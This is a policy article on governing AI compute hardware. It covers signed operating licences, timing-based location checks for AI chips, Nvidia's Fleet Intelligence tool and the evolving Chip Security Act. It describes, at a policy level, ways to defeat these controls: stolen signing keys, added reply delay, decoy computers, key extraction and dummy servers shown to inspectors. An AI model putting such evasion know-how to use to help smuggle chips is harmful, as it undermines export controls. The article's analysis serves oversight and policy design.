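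A chip accepts any licence that carries the right signature. Someone with a copy of the regulator's private key could therefore sign licences for every chip set up to accept that key, and the licences would pass the chips' checks even if those checks worked correctly. The thief would have to steal the key only once, whether for ten chips or 10,000, whereas breaking into chips one at a time takes more work for each additional chip.

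Losing the key would be almost as bad. Petrie points out that if an attacker or an accident destroyed every copy, nobody could issue another licence and the chips would be permanently disabled. Backups in several places would prevent this, but each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

Petrie's remedy for theft is to split the authority, so that several organizations have to sign each licence. Suppose that in a given year each organization has a 1 percent chance of losing its key to a thief and, separately, a 1 percent chance of being unable to sign when needed. If these events are independent, the risks are:

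| Signatures needed | A thief can issue licences | Nobody can issue licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring two signatures out of three reduces the risks of both key theft and outages. Requiring all three makes theft extremely unlikely, but it triples the risk of an outage and gives each organization a veto. Either arrangement would help less if all three organizations used the same software, since one flaw might expose every key.

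Recovering from a stolen key would be hard in some designs. Petrie's 2025 version builds the regulator's public key into the circuits so that owners can't replace it, but then the regulator can't either. Using a different key for each batch of chips would limit the loss to one batch. In the firmware version, the manufacturer could send out an update with a new key, but the thief would not install it. A flexHEG that required new firmware every three months would handle this better, because the thief's chips would stop working at the next deadline.

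The thief could get past that deadline with the manufacturer's firmware-signing key, a separate secret that would let anyone with the right skills remove the licence check. The manufacturer could also disable the check by mistake. If it signs a faulty version of its firmware, a chip that has not been updated to a later version can run the faulty one indefinitely, much as miners kept using the driver that Nvidia released by accident in 2021.

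### How strong does the lock have to be?

Commercial security features have a discouraging record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists repeated breaches of SGX, the Intel feature that protects data in memory from other software. Engineers designed most such features to guard against outsiders, not the chip's owner.

Lennart Heim, who studies how governments might regulate computing power, helped write RAND's proposal. He also co-wrote a 2024 paper that described remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). These positions are compatible, since someone can think licensing deserves research money without wanting a government to relax its export controls because of it. Specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy reached a similar view at the August 2024 workshop behind O'Gara and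 colleagues' paper. They saw licences as a tool for cases where the risk justified them, and left open basic questions such as what to meter and whether existing start-up checks were secure enough.

The designers reply that an imperfect lock can still be useful. Petrie worries most about attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips, and much less about delicate laboratory work on a single chip. The 2025 design aims to stop a secret $1 billion project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. That is a demanding target, because the budget would allow $100,000 per chip. No one has yet built and tested the design.

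Designers disagree about whether tampering has to be impossible or only detectable. The memo on Bengio's website calls for a lock that nobody can bypass. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rejects this standard in favor of hardware that reveals tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections. Detection is probably enough for a data center that inspectors can visit, and it would be available sooner. It is not much use against smuggling, because the authorities can't check a chip for tampering if they don't know where it is.

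If the operator of a known data center agrees to stop in an emergency, it can also use the cruder method of cutting the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that others could confirm this from the site's electricity use. Licences are most useful for chips that a government can't reach, and those chips also need the strongest locks.

Licences do have one advantage over limits on how many chips can work together. Developers are getting better at training AI models across distant sites with slow connections, which makes those limits easier to evade. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to matter less for licensing, because every chip in the network would still need its own licence.

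### What the issuer could learn, and what it could refuse

A basic licence does not require the regulator to see anyone's data or programs. But a regulator that issued allowances of clock cycles would learn roughly how heavily each company used its chips, which would be valuable to competitors. Petrie's security blocks would also need to send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data to request their licences, and Petrie admits that operators of isolated data centers may worry that other data could leave the same way.

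FlexHEGs raise a bigger privacy problem, since the second processor can read all of the chip's traffic. Their designers would publish the whole design for anyone to inspect and have the processor release only general statements, such as confirmation that a training run stayed under a certain limit. This would help with accidental leaks and hidden functions, but an owner would still have to trust that the device in the rack matched the published design.

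Critics object more strongly to the power to refuse a licence. A blogger writing as struct (2024) compared the CNAS and RAND designs to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and music to control how buyers use them. *Resourced Authority* concludes that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, whatever the official arrangements. With a dead man's switch, a government that held the key could shut down a foreign company's chips by leaving its licence application unanswered during a trade dispute, and it might be hard to tell whether the delay was deliberate.

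*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this the main objection to remote disablement, which it rates as politically speculative because many states would not accept another country's control over their computers. To answer this objection, Petrie would keep the decision away from chip makers, which might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. FlexHEGs could also require the consent of several governments and permanently exempt some kinds of work from the rules. CNAS (2024) accepts that some designs for hardware controls are undesirable, but cites the security chip in Apple's products as a design that puts customers' privacy first.

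Shared control is probably the best of these answers, but it is the least developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype for the related idea of requiring several parties to approve each large training run, and no settled plan for what happens when one of them fails to reply. Any member can shut the system down if silence counts as refusal, while a member that objects has to act before the deadline if silence counts as consent.

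CNAS also argued that governments could install the mechanisms and leave them inactive until needed. This would save time in an emergency and spare operators from renewals until then. A foreign buyer might find this less reassuring, since a government could activate the mechanisms after the buyer has paid for the chips and built a data center around them.

### The chips already in use

Operating licences built into new chips would not cover chips already made. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are producing growing numbers of chips without these mechanisms, so they prefer methods that can be added to existing hardware.

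Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued, an 18-month wait for locked chips would multiply the unlocked stock by about 3.5:

2^(18/10) ≈ 3.5

A four-year wait would multiply the computing power of chips without locks by about 28. Once every new chip had a lock, the same growth would reduce the older chips' share of all computing power to half after ten months and about a tenth after 33 months, assuming none wore out.

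But the old chips would still work even as their share fell, and buyers who could not get a licence would pay more for them. After a four-year wait, even 1 percent of the unlocked stock would have more than a quarter as much computing power as all the Nvidia chips in use when the wait began.

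## Location verification and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Location verification could cover many chips that a licensing scheme would miss, because a chip that already holds a secret signing key needs only new software to take part. Errors also do less harm to an honest operator, since in the usual versions a failed check produces a report and the chip keeps working. Nvidia announced a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and let customers decide whether to install it. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require the tool for neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

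### Turning delay into distance

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended timing a chip's replies to find out where it is. A basic check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the round trip took.
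4. It converts that time into the greatest distance the chip could be from the landmark.

The conversion is

maximum distance = (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Light in a vacuum travels 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 km of distance. Light in glass fibre travels about two-thirds as fast, which lowers the limit to about 100 km.

| Round-trip time | Farthest possible distance, vacuum | Farthest possible distance, fibre |
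|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 8 ms | 1,200 km | 800 km |
| 26 ms | 3,900 km | 2,600 km |

Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore. A chip that responds to a Singapore server in 8 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen, because even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could travel at most 1,200 km each way in that time. Through fibre, a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. The response time to one such server, called a landmark, only places the chip somewhere inside a circle, but with several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

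Internet traffic is slower than these limits because cables rarely run straight and routers delay the signal, so designers calibrate their landmarks. An unsigned technical outline with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would have landmarks ping one another across known distances to produce a curve that about 95 percent of the measurements fall under. Each landmark would then ping the chip about 20 times and use the fastest reply, which was probably delayed least by congestion.

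Calibration gives smaller circles but weaker proof. Suppose the curve allows 60 km per millisecond. Someone with a chip in Shenzhen could rent dark fibre (cable that carries no one else's traffic) and answer the Singapore server in as little as 26 milliseconds. The curve would then place the chip within 1,560 km of Singapore, but Shenzhen is more than 1,000 km outside that circle. IAPS warns about this attack. It would not fool a regulator who used the vacuum limit, which allows 3,900 km in 26 milliseconds and so gives a circle that includes Shenzhen.

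For a data center in Malaysia or Singapore, the vacuum limit is probably good enough. If chips in Kuala Lumpur took 10 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, that would still show they were within 1,500 km of it, which rules out Shenzhen. Taiwan is harder because the strait between it and mainland China is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A landmark on the Taiwanese side would have to receive an answer in less than 0.9 milliseconds to rule out the mainland by the same standard. The outline recommends especially dense landmarks there, and perhaps satellite positioning as a second check.

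### What a slow reply means

An owner can easily delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls round-trip time one-sided evidence. A quick reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away.

If the owner of a chip in Singapore added 20 milliseconds to its 8-millisecond reply, the fibre circle would grow from 800 km to 2,800 km and include Shenzhen and most of Southeast Asia. The owner of a smuggled chip could also add delay to make its location uncertain, but this could never make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it were in Singapore.

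The rule therefore has to require owners to show that their chips are in a permitted place. If a regulator had to prove that a chip was in China, a smuggler could defeat the system by answering slowly, which enlarges the circle within which the chip could be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that a suspiciously large circle could itself prompt an investigation.

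Honest operators with poor connections would sometimes prompt inquiries too. If 1 percent of 100,000 lawful chips answered too slowly on a given day, the regulator would have 1,000 chips to ask about. The outline proposes flagging a chip only if it answers slowly and consistently over hours or days. This helps with temporary congestion, but every chip in a data center with a permanently roundabout connection would still fail every day. Renting a server closer to the building should fix that.

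A wrongly flagged operator would have to answer questions or admit an inspector, which is much less disruptive than losing the use of 100,000 chips. IAPS also describes a stricter version, "region locking," in which a chip whose location can't be verified slows down or stops, so a false refusal would do as much harm as a failed operating licence.

### Making sure the right chip answered

The timing doesn't identify which machine replied, so the method depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. Anyone who copied the key to an ordinary computer in Singapore could ship the chip to Shenzhen and leave the computer behind to reply in its place.

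Without the key, a decoy computer in Singapore would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen for signing, and the delay would show that the chip isn't in Singapore. But most AI chips can't communicate with a landmark on their own, so the server's main processor passes the messages along. The outline stresses that this processor must only relay signed messages and never be able to sign them itself.

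James Petrie, who designed several of the operating licences, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns, however, that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key with laboratory tools such as focused ion beams. Since each chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat this delicate work for every chip.

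Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program has parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs slightly from chip to chip. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. Tee and Happel acknowledge that picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of 100,000.

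Speed is another problem, since each run took about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by only 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel through fibre from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. An owner who made the program run 1 percent faster could hide that round trip. The fingerprint might still be useful as an occasional check that the key has not moved to another machine, while quick signed replies measured the distance.

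### Other ways to find a chip

Satellite positioning and internet addresses are much more precise than timing, but they are easy to fake. IAPS compared the first three methods below. The last two rows draw on *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide to checks governments could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Precision | Main weakness |
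|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | About 3 to 100 m | Weak indoors; about $200 of equipment can fake a signal |
| Nearby networks and internet addresses | About 50 to 500 m in good conditions | Depends on insecure systems that owners can manipulate |
| Reply timing | About 10 to 1,000 km | Needs landmarks and a secret key |
| On-site inspection | Exact | Expensive, and the owner may stage it |
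| Random return of chips | Shows the chip was within shipping range | Swapped labels or replicas |

An internet address shows which network a computer uses, but a company can hide the computer's location by routing its traffic through a machine in another country. Enforcing export rules mostly requires knowing which country a chip is in, so timing, which is usually right to within 100 km and hard to fake, is more useful than a method that is right to within 3 metres only when the owner is honest.

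Inspectors can be fooled too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers stood in for equipment already shipped to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works. Inspectors could also have a powered-on chip sign a message, which a dummy could not do.

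Random return requests would give an owner 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a US embassy or similar office. A small sample could be surprisingly informative. If a company has diverted a share f of its chips, the chance that n random requests include at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a company had diverted a tenth of its chips, asking it to hand over 29 randomly chosen chips for inspection at an embassy would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the diversion, whether it had bought 1,000 chips or 100,000. But embassy staff would have to recognise a replica, and customers would have to part with expensive hardware at short notice.

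Specialists disagree about how good this method is. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that CSET found only timing checks and physical inspections verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to use. CSET judged mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software too insecure.

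CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. The scenarios all use the same basic model, so they are not independent tests, but the advantage of timing checks does not seem to depend on a single favorable assumption. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results, which is sensible because smuggled servers can't be seized remotely.

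### How accurate are timing checks?

Published accuracy figures range widely, partly because they measure different things. The outline cites research that located computers to within about 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, with similar results in the United States using 450. FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a bill to require location checks, gives a median error of about 60 miles (97 km) and may be drawing on the same research. The Center for AI Safety, which also supports the bill, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km).

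The most optimistic recent figure for accuracy is "about 20 miles at best," or 32 km. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) took it from a Tech Times article that attributed it to CSET. A signal in fibre travels 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a brief delay in a router could spoil the measurement. A check this coarse could not reliably tell neighbouring data centers apart, and it might not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait.

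FAI says a median error of 60 miles ensures near-perfect accuracy about which country a chip is in, but a median can't support that claim, because half the errors are larger than that and some could be very large. The important measure for enforcement is how often a lawful chip fails to prove that it is in a permitted country. That rate depends on how close the chip is to a restricted country as well as on the method. An error of 300 km could make a chip in Taipei appear to be in mainland China, but it would be harmless in Kuala Lumpur, which is much farther from China.

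Researchers have demonstrated location verification on Nvidia's H100 using servers from Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype rudimentary. It is good evidence that a chip can sign timed replies, but much weaker evidence of how a network would perform across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be trying to cheat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress’ proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, which opposes the bill, calls geolocation technology potentially brittle and untested at scale. The criticism that it is untested at scale was fair when Nvidia's tool was new, but Nvidia could now answer it by publishing error rates from the chips the tool already covers.

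Estimates of the number of landmarks also vary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the IAPS paper for "several dozen." Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, and the total comes to

100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million, up to 500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million

Avellar and Grunewald give the same range, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. The original IAPS paper estimated that the whole scheme would cost under $1 million for several years, so the estimate has grown a good deal, but it is still small. Spread over 100,000 chips, the larger figure is $125 per chip per year, or about 0.4 percent of the price of a $30,000 chip. Renting existing servers, as in the H100 demonstration, could make it cheaper.

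### Chips that never answer

Timing checks work only after someone installs a chip, switches it on and connects it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method can't locate a chip during shipping or storage. Much of the smuggling happens during those stages. Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them on to China. A company that plans to close after one shipment is unlikely to install tracking software before shipping the chips.

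A chip's failure to report can still be a clue if someone keeps a register of which chips should be reporting. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data center GPUs in which operators physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to ordinary faults. If 4,000 of its chips had never reported, an investigator would have good reason to visit. A company that secretly sold 20 a year could blame hardware failures, although an investigator could ask to see the broken chips.

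The owner of a secure data center may also have a lawful reason to keep its machines off the internet. A regulator could exempt the data center and send inspectors instead, but smugglers could hide chips at any exempt site. A landmark inside the building might work if the owner could not tamper with it, since an attacker who controlled a landmark could falsify the travel times.

Location checks also miss remote rental, which the Commerce Department's November rule addresses separately. Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the original proposal to track chips was not viable and could do more harm than good. That objection is too sweeping, because a check that catches chips moved to China is useful even if it misses rentals. But as smuggling gets harder, Chinese companies will have more reason to rent, so location checks may address a smaller share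 of the problem.

### Nvidia's optional software

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported on December 9, 2025, that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in and had been demonstrating it privately for several months. The software would be optional for customers and would use the chips' confidential computing features, which let a chip prove its identity.

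Nvidia was reluctant to call this a location tracker. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company was developing a service to monitor the "health, integrity, and inventory" of customers' GPUs (*Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*). Reuters' sources said the service would time messages between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers, and locate chips about as precisely as ordinary internet-based services do. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that when Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence that month, it confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate a chip's country but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

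By May 2026, Nvidia was promoting Fleet Intelligence in a blog post as a managed service, also available as an open-source project. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and that the post listed three uses: seeing all of a company's GPUs worldwide, monitoring their health, and checking cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them.

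A data center operator might want these features anyway. Failing GPUs interrupt expensive work, and a company with chips on three continents may want to see them all on one screen. Fleet Intelligence therefore combines a tool that serves the owner with one that can be used to enforce a rule against the owner. Operators should be more willing to install this combination than a location check alone, especially since it is free. But the number who install it voluntarily doesn't measure how many want their chips' locations verified.

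### How the option became a requirement

The first sign that Nvidia was pressing companies to join Fleet Intelligence came in Southeast Asia. On November 6, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Providers could presumably still buy chips without that status, so the pressure was commercial and fairly mild.

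Nvidia went further on November 30, when it said in a press release that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for non-US neoclouds. It described Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and Nvidia would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that products were where they should be.

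Nvidia did not give the total number of chips in use, so it is hard to judge how significant 100,000 is. One estimate cited by Tavenner is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, more than four times as many as Fleet Intelligence covers. The two groups probably overlap very little, because the customers who installed the tool while it was optional presumably did not have smuggled chips.

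The requirement partly solves that problem by covering companies that would not have volunteered. But it may be hard to apply to buyers that Nvidia never deals with directly. Many chips pass from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor and a reseller before they reach the company that uses them. Avellar and Grunewald find only a few major distributors but a much more scattered network of resellers. Nvidia could require each seller to pass the condition on, but a dishonest reseller could ignore it. A smuggler could also avoid describing itself as a neocloud.

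Nvidia had apparently thought such tracking feasible for some time. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the location bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could implement the bill's safeguards, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia did not put this in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm. But the company had already demonstrated similar software by then, which makes Foster's account easy to believe.

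### What Nvidia has not disclosed

The press release gives no start date and no list of covered chips. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia also has not said what will happen to an operator that refuses, or whether the Bureau of Industry and Security will receive data outside its audits. An operator that refuses might lose its next shipment, lose its partner status or face no penalty. A neocloud that has already bought all the chips it needs would have very different incentives in each case.

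Fleet Intelligence may have a significant gap in its coverage of older chips. It relies on signed reports, which Nvidia says work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. That would exclude the older H100, even though the independent demonstration used one. The tool might still display an older chip's health and reported location, but an owner could more easily falsify an unsigned report.

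Nvidia also has not published the tool's error rates or the number and locations of its landmarks. Keeping some landmarks secret could make sense, because an attacker who knew where they were might plan faster routes to them. Nvidia has less excuse for withholding the error rates, because a neocloud would want to know how often the tool puts a lawful chip in the wrong country, and a government would want to know how often it misses a chip that has moved.

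Many customers will also wonder whether Nvidia could use the software to switch off their chips. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors, as Transformer reported, but that statement was about the chips and came before the company announced Fleet Intelligence. Software can measure a chip's location without being able to disable the chip. Nvidia has released the tool as open source, so customers can examine the code, but they can't see everything that happens to their data on Nvidia's servers. An owner who altered the code could delay or suppress a chip's replies, but would need the secret key to forge one.

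### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Nvidia made its announcement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee. Senators from both parties asked about smuggled chips, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Martin reports that US authorities were investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling to China. Huang had reportedly been forced out by Nvidia's board in November and reinstated 11 days later.

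Given this timing, political pressure probably hastened the requirement. The board had also created a committee on national security and export controls on November 17, and the press release announced a new chief compliance officer and a vice president for global intelligence. But the scandal can't be the only cause, since the reported rule for Southeast Asian partners came before Huang's resignation, and Nvidia had developed the software a year earlier.

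Huang's position changed considerably. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," as Transformer reported. In his written testimony of December 3, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, but said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together.

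Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. Both statements are about beliefs, so they could be true even if Megaspeed did divert chips. He promised that Nvidia would keep investigating and would cooperate with government inquiries.

Reliable location records could help in a case like this by showing whether a customer's chips had stayed where the customer said they were. They would not help with another complaint from the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, that Chinese developers were remotely using chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

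### Resellers and the price of approval

The new requirement came alongside tighter export rules for several Southeast Asian countries, so reactions to the tool are hard to separate from reactions to the rules. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems and has a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the changes were "another hurdle." He worried about "vilifying an entire region" and said that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

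He was much less troubled by Fleet Intelligence itself. If promising to install it would help his customers get approval to buy GPUs, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it."

Rudometkin is only one reseller, and the chips being monitored would not be his. But his answer fits CNAS's proposal that governments ease exports of chips with verification features. A customer in Malaysia who needs Nvidia's chips may readily accept a free location check if the alternative is a long wait for a licence. So far, though, Nvidia has told customers that they must install the tool, and the government has not promised that installing it will get them their chips sooner.

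## The Chip Security Act and US export rules

Nvidia could drop its Fleet Intelligence requirement as easily as it introduced it, and the requirement does not bind other chip makers. The Chip Security Act would put verification of exported AI chips into US law. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add the act to the annual defense bill but had not released the final text. Lawmakers had by then loosened the act considerably, so that the Commerce Department could meet the act's main requirement with inspections alone.

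### The smuggling behind the bill

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. A 2025 CNAS paper estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate Tavenner cited, more than 450,000 over 2024 and 2025, averages about 225,000 a year, which is within CNAS's range.

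At $30,000 per chip, the smuggled chips in CNAS's lowest estimate would be worth $300 million, and those in its median estimate $4.2 billion. A network of landmark servers might cost up to $12.5 million a year, the price of about 420 chips. That is much less than the value of even the lowest estimate, but it excludes the cost of inspectors and any sales lost to foreign rivals.

Prosecutions have exposed only a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case in Texas involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. That is roughly 5,300 chips, less than 4 percent of CNAS's median estimate for a single year. Prosecutors alleged that some defendants told sellers the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that did not need a licence, then relabelled the chips in American warehouses.

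The Super Micro case, which involved alleged dummy servers, had more effect in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the company, and *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the indictment had given the bill new urgency. By December 3, even Jensen Huang, who had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, acknowledged to senators that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

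### How the text changed

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, including Bill Foster. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The committee passed a looser version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a further revised version to the House defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

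| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification | Reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable | The same checks, as far as Commerce's own report recommends |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reports to Commerce | Licence holders must report credible evidence of diversion or tampering | Rule must require reports when a check can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Rule may require such reports |
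| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due in 1 year | Due in 2 years | Due in 2 years, then annually for 3 years |
| If Commerce finds them appropriate | Must require them within 2 years of the study | May require them within 2 years of the study | May require them within 2 years of the study |

The original wording appears in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July redraft that shows the old deadlines beside the new ones. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that criticizes the bill as too weak, quotes the main provisions of the March version.

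The 2026 texts are stricter than the original in one respect, the threshold for reporting a problem. The May 2025 text would have required a company to report only if it learned of evidence that a chip had been moved or tampered with. Under the March 2026 text, a company would have to report if it failed to confirm that the chip had *not* gone to a prohibited country. This suits timing checks, because a slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. But the June text changed "must" to "may," so Commerce could leave out the reporting duty altogether.

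Implementation would also be slow. If the law took effect in late December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress a report in July 2027, proposed rules in September and final rules in December. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, if at all. Rehman thinks these deadlines are far too long and assumes the chip industry lobbied for them. A year seems generous for software Nvidia already offers, but less so for a rule that must also cover other manufacturers and go through public consultation.

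### What would count as a chip security mechanism

The June text lists three mechanisms and lets Commerce approve others:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic attestations by an American company, or another company that Commerce trusts, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server

Commerce may choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. An American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia might be able to certify its own chips, while a nearby Malaysian neocloud would have to install location software. A sensible reason for the difference is that a large American company that cheated would have much more to lose than a newly formed reseller. The Malaysian company could still see the rule as favoring its American competitor.

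Audits are the option most open to abuse. Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that a company with enough warning could move incriminating objects before the auditors arrived. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits when it writes the rules.

The act would cover advanced data center processors, under export categories that include Nvidia's AI chips. It would exempt chips in the United States, as well as gaming cards, even though some of those cards are powerful enough to run AI models. The domestic exemption matters for cases like the one in Texas. An honest exporter would have to add the mechanism, but a smuggler who buys chips as a domestic customer and ships them abroad with false papers would avoid that requirement. Manufacturers could close much of this gap by putting the same software on every chip they sell.

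Under another condition, Commerce may require only techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the day the act becomes law. This gives chip makers a reason to sound pessimistic about the technology and to avoid demonstrating strong checks before then, because showing that a check works would make it easier for Commerce to require it. Nvidia has already gone a long way towards showing that location software works, but the incentive still applies to anything stronger. New Jersey's 2002 smart gun law created a similar incentive, because bringing a working product to market helped to trigger a mandate. The effect is weaker here because the act has a fixed deadline, and Commerce could still require audits if every technical method proved impractical.

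### The clause on kill switches

The 2025 bill would have had the government study two ideas that went well beyond location. One was workload verification, or checking what kind of work a chip is doing. The other was changing how an illegally acquired chip functions, which could include disabling it. Neither is on the June 2026 study list, although Commerce must still examine any other method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation."

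The bill's sponsors also added a clause to reassure buyers that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Geofencing here means restricting what a chip can do outside an approved area, much like the region locking that IAPS described. The June version similarly does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

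The clause is weaker than it looks, because a law that does not direct an agency to require something may still allow the agency to require it. In 1974, by contrast, Congress barred federal safety standards from requiring seat-belt interlocks. The Chip Security Act contains no such ban, and it preserves any enforcement powers Commerce has under other laws. A lawyer might argue that those powers already allow Commerce to make a shutdown function a condition of an export licence.

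Foreign buyers must also consider later laws. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The licence would be enforced against the chip's owner. The bill may not pass, but a customer in Singapore who is told that location software is only for reporting has some reason to ask how long that will remain true.

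### Is the requirement feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But in an account of his private talks with Nvidia, which MIT Technology Review published on November 12, Foster summed up the company's reaction to the technical requirements as "yeah, of course we can do this."

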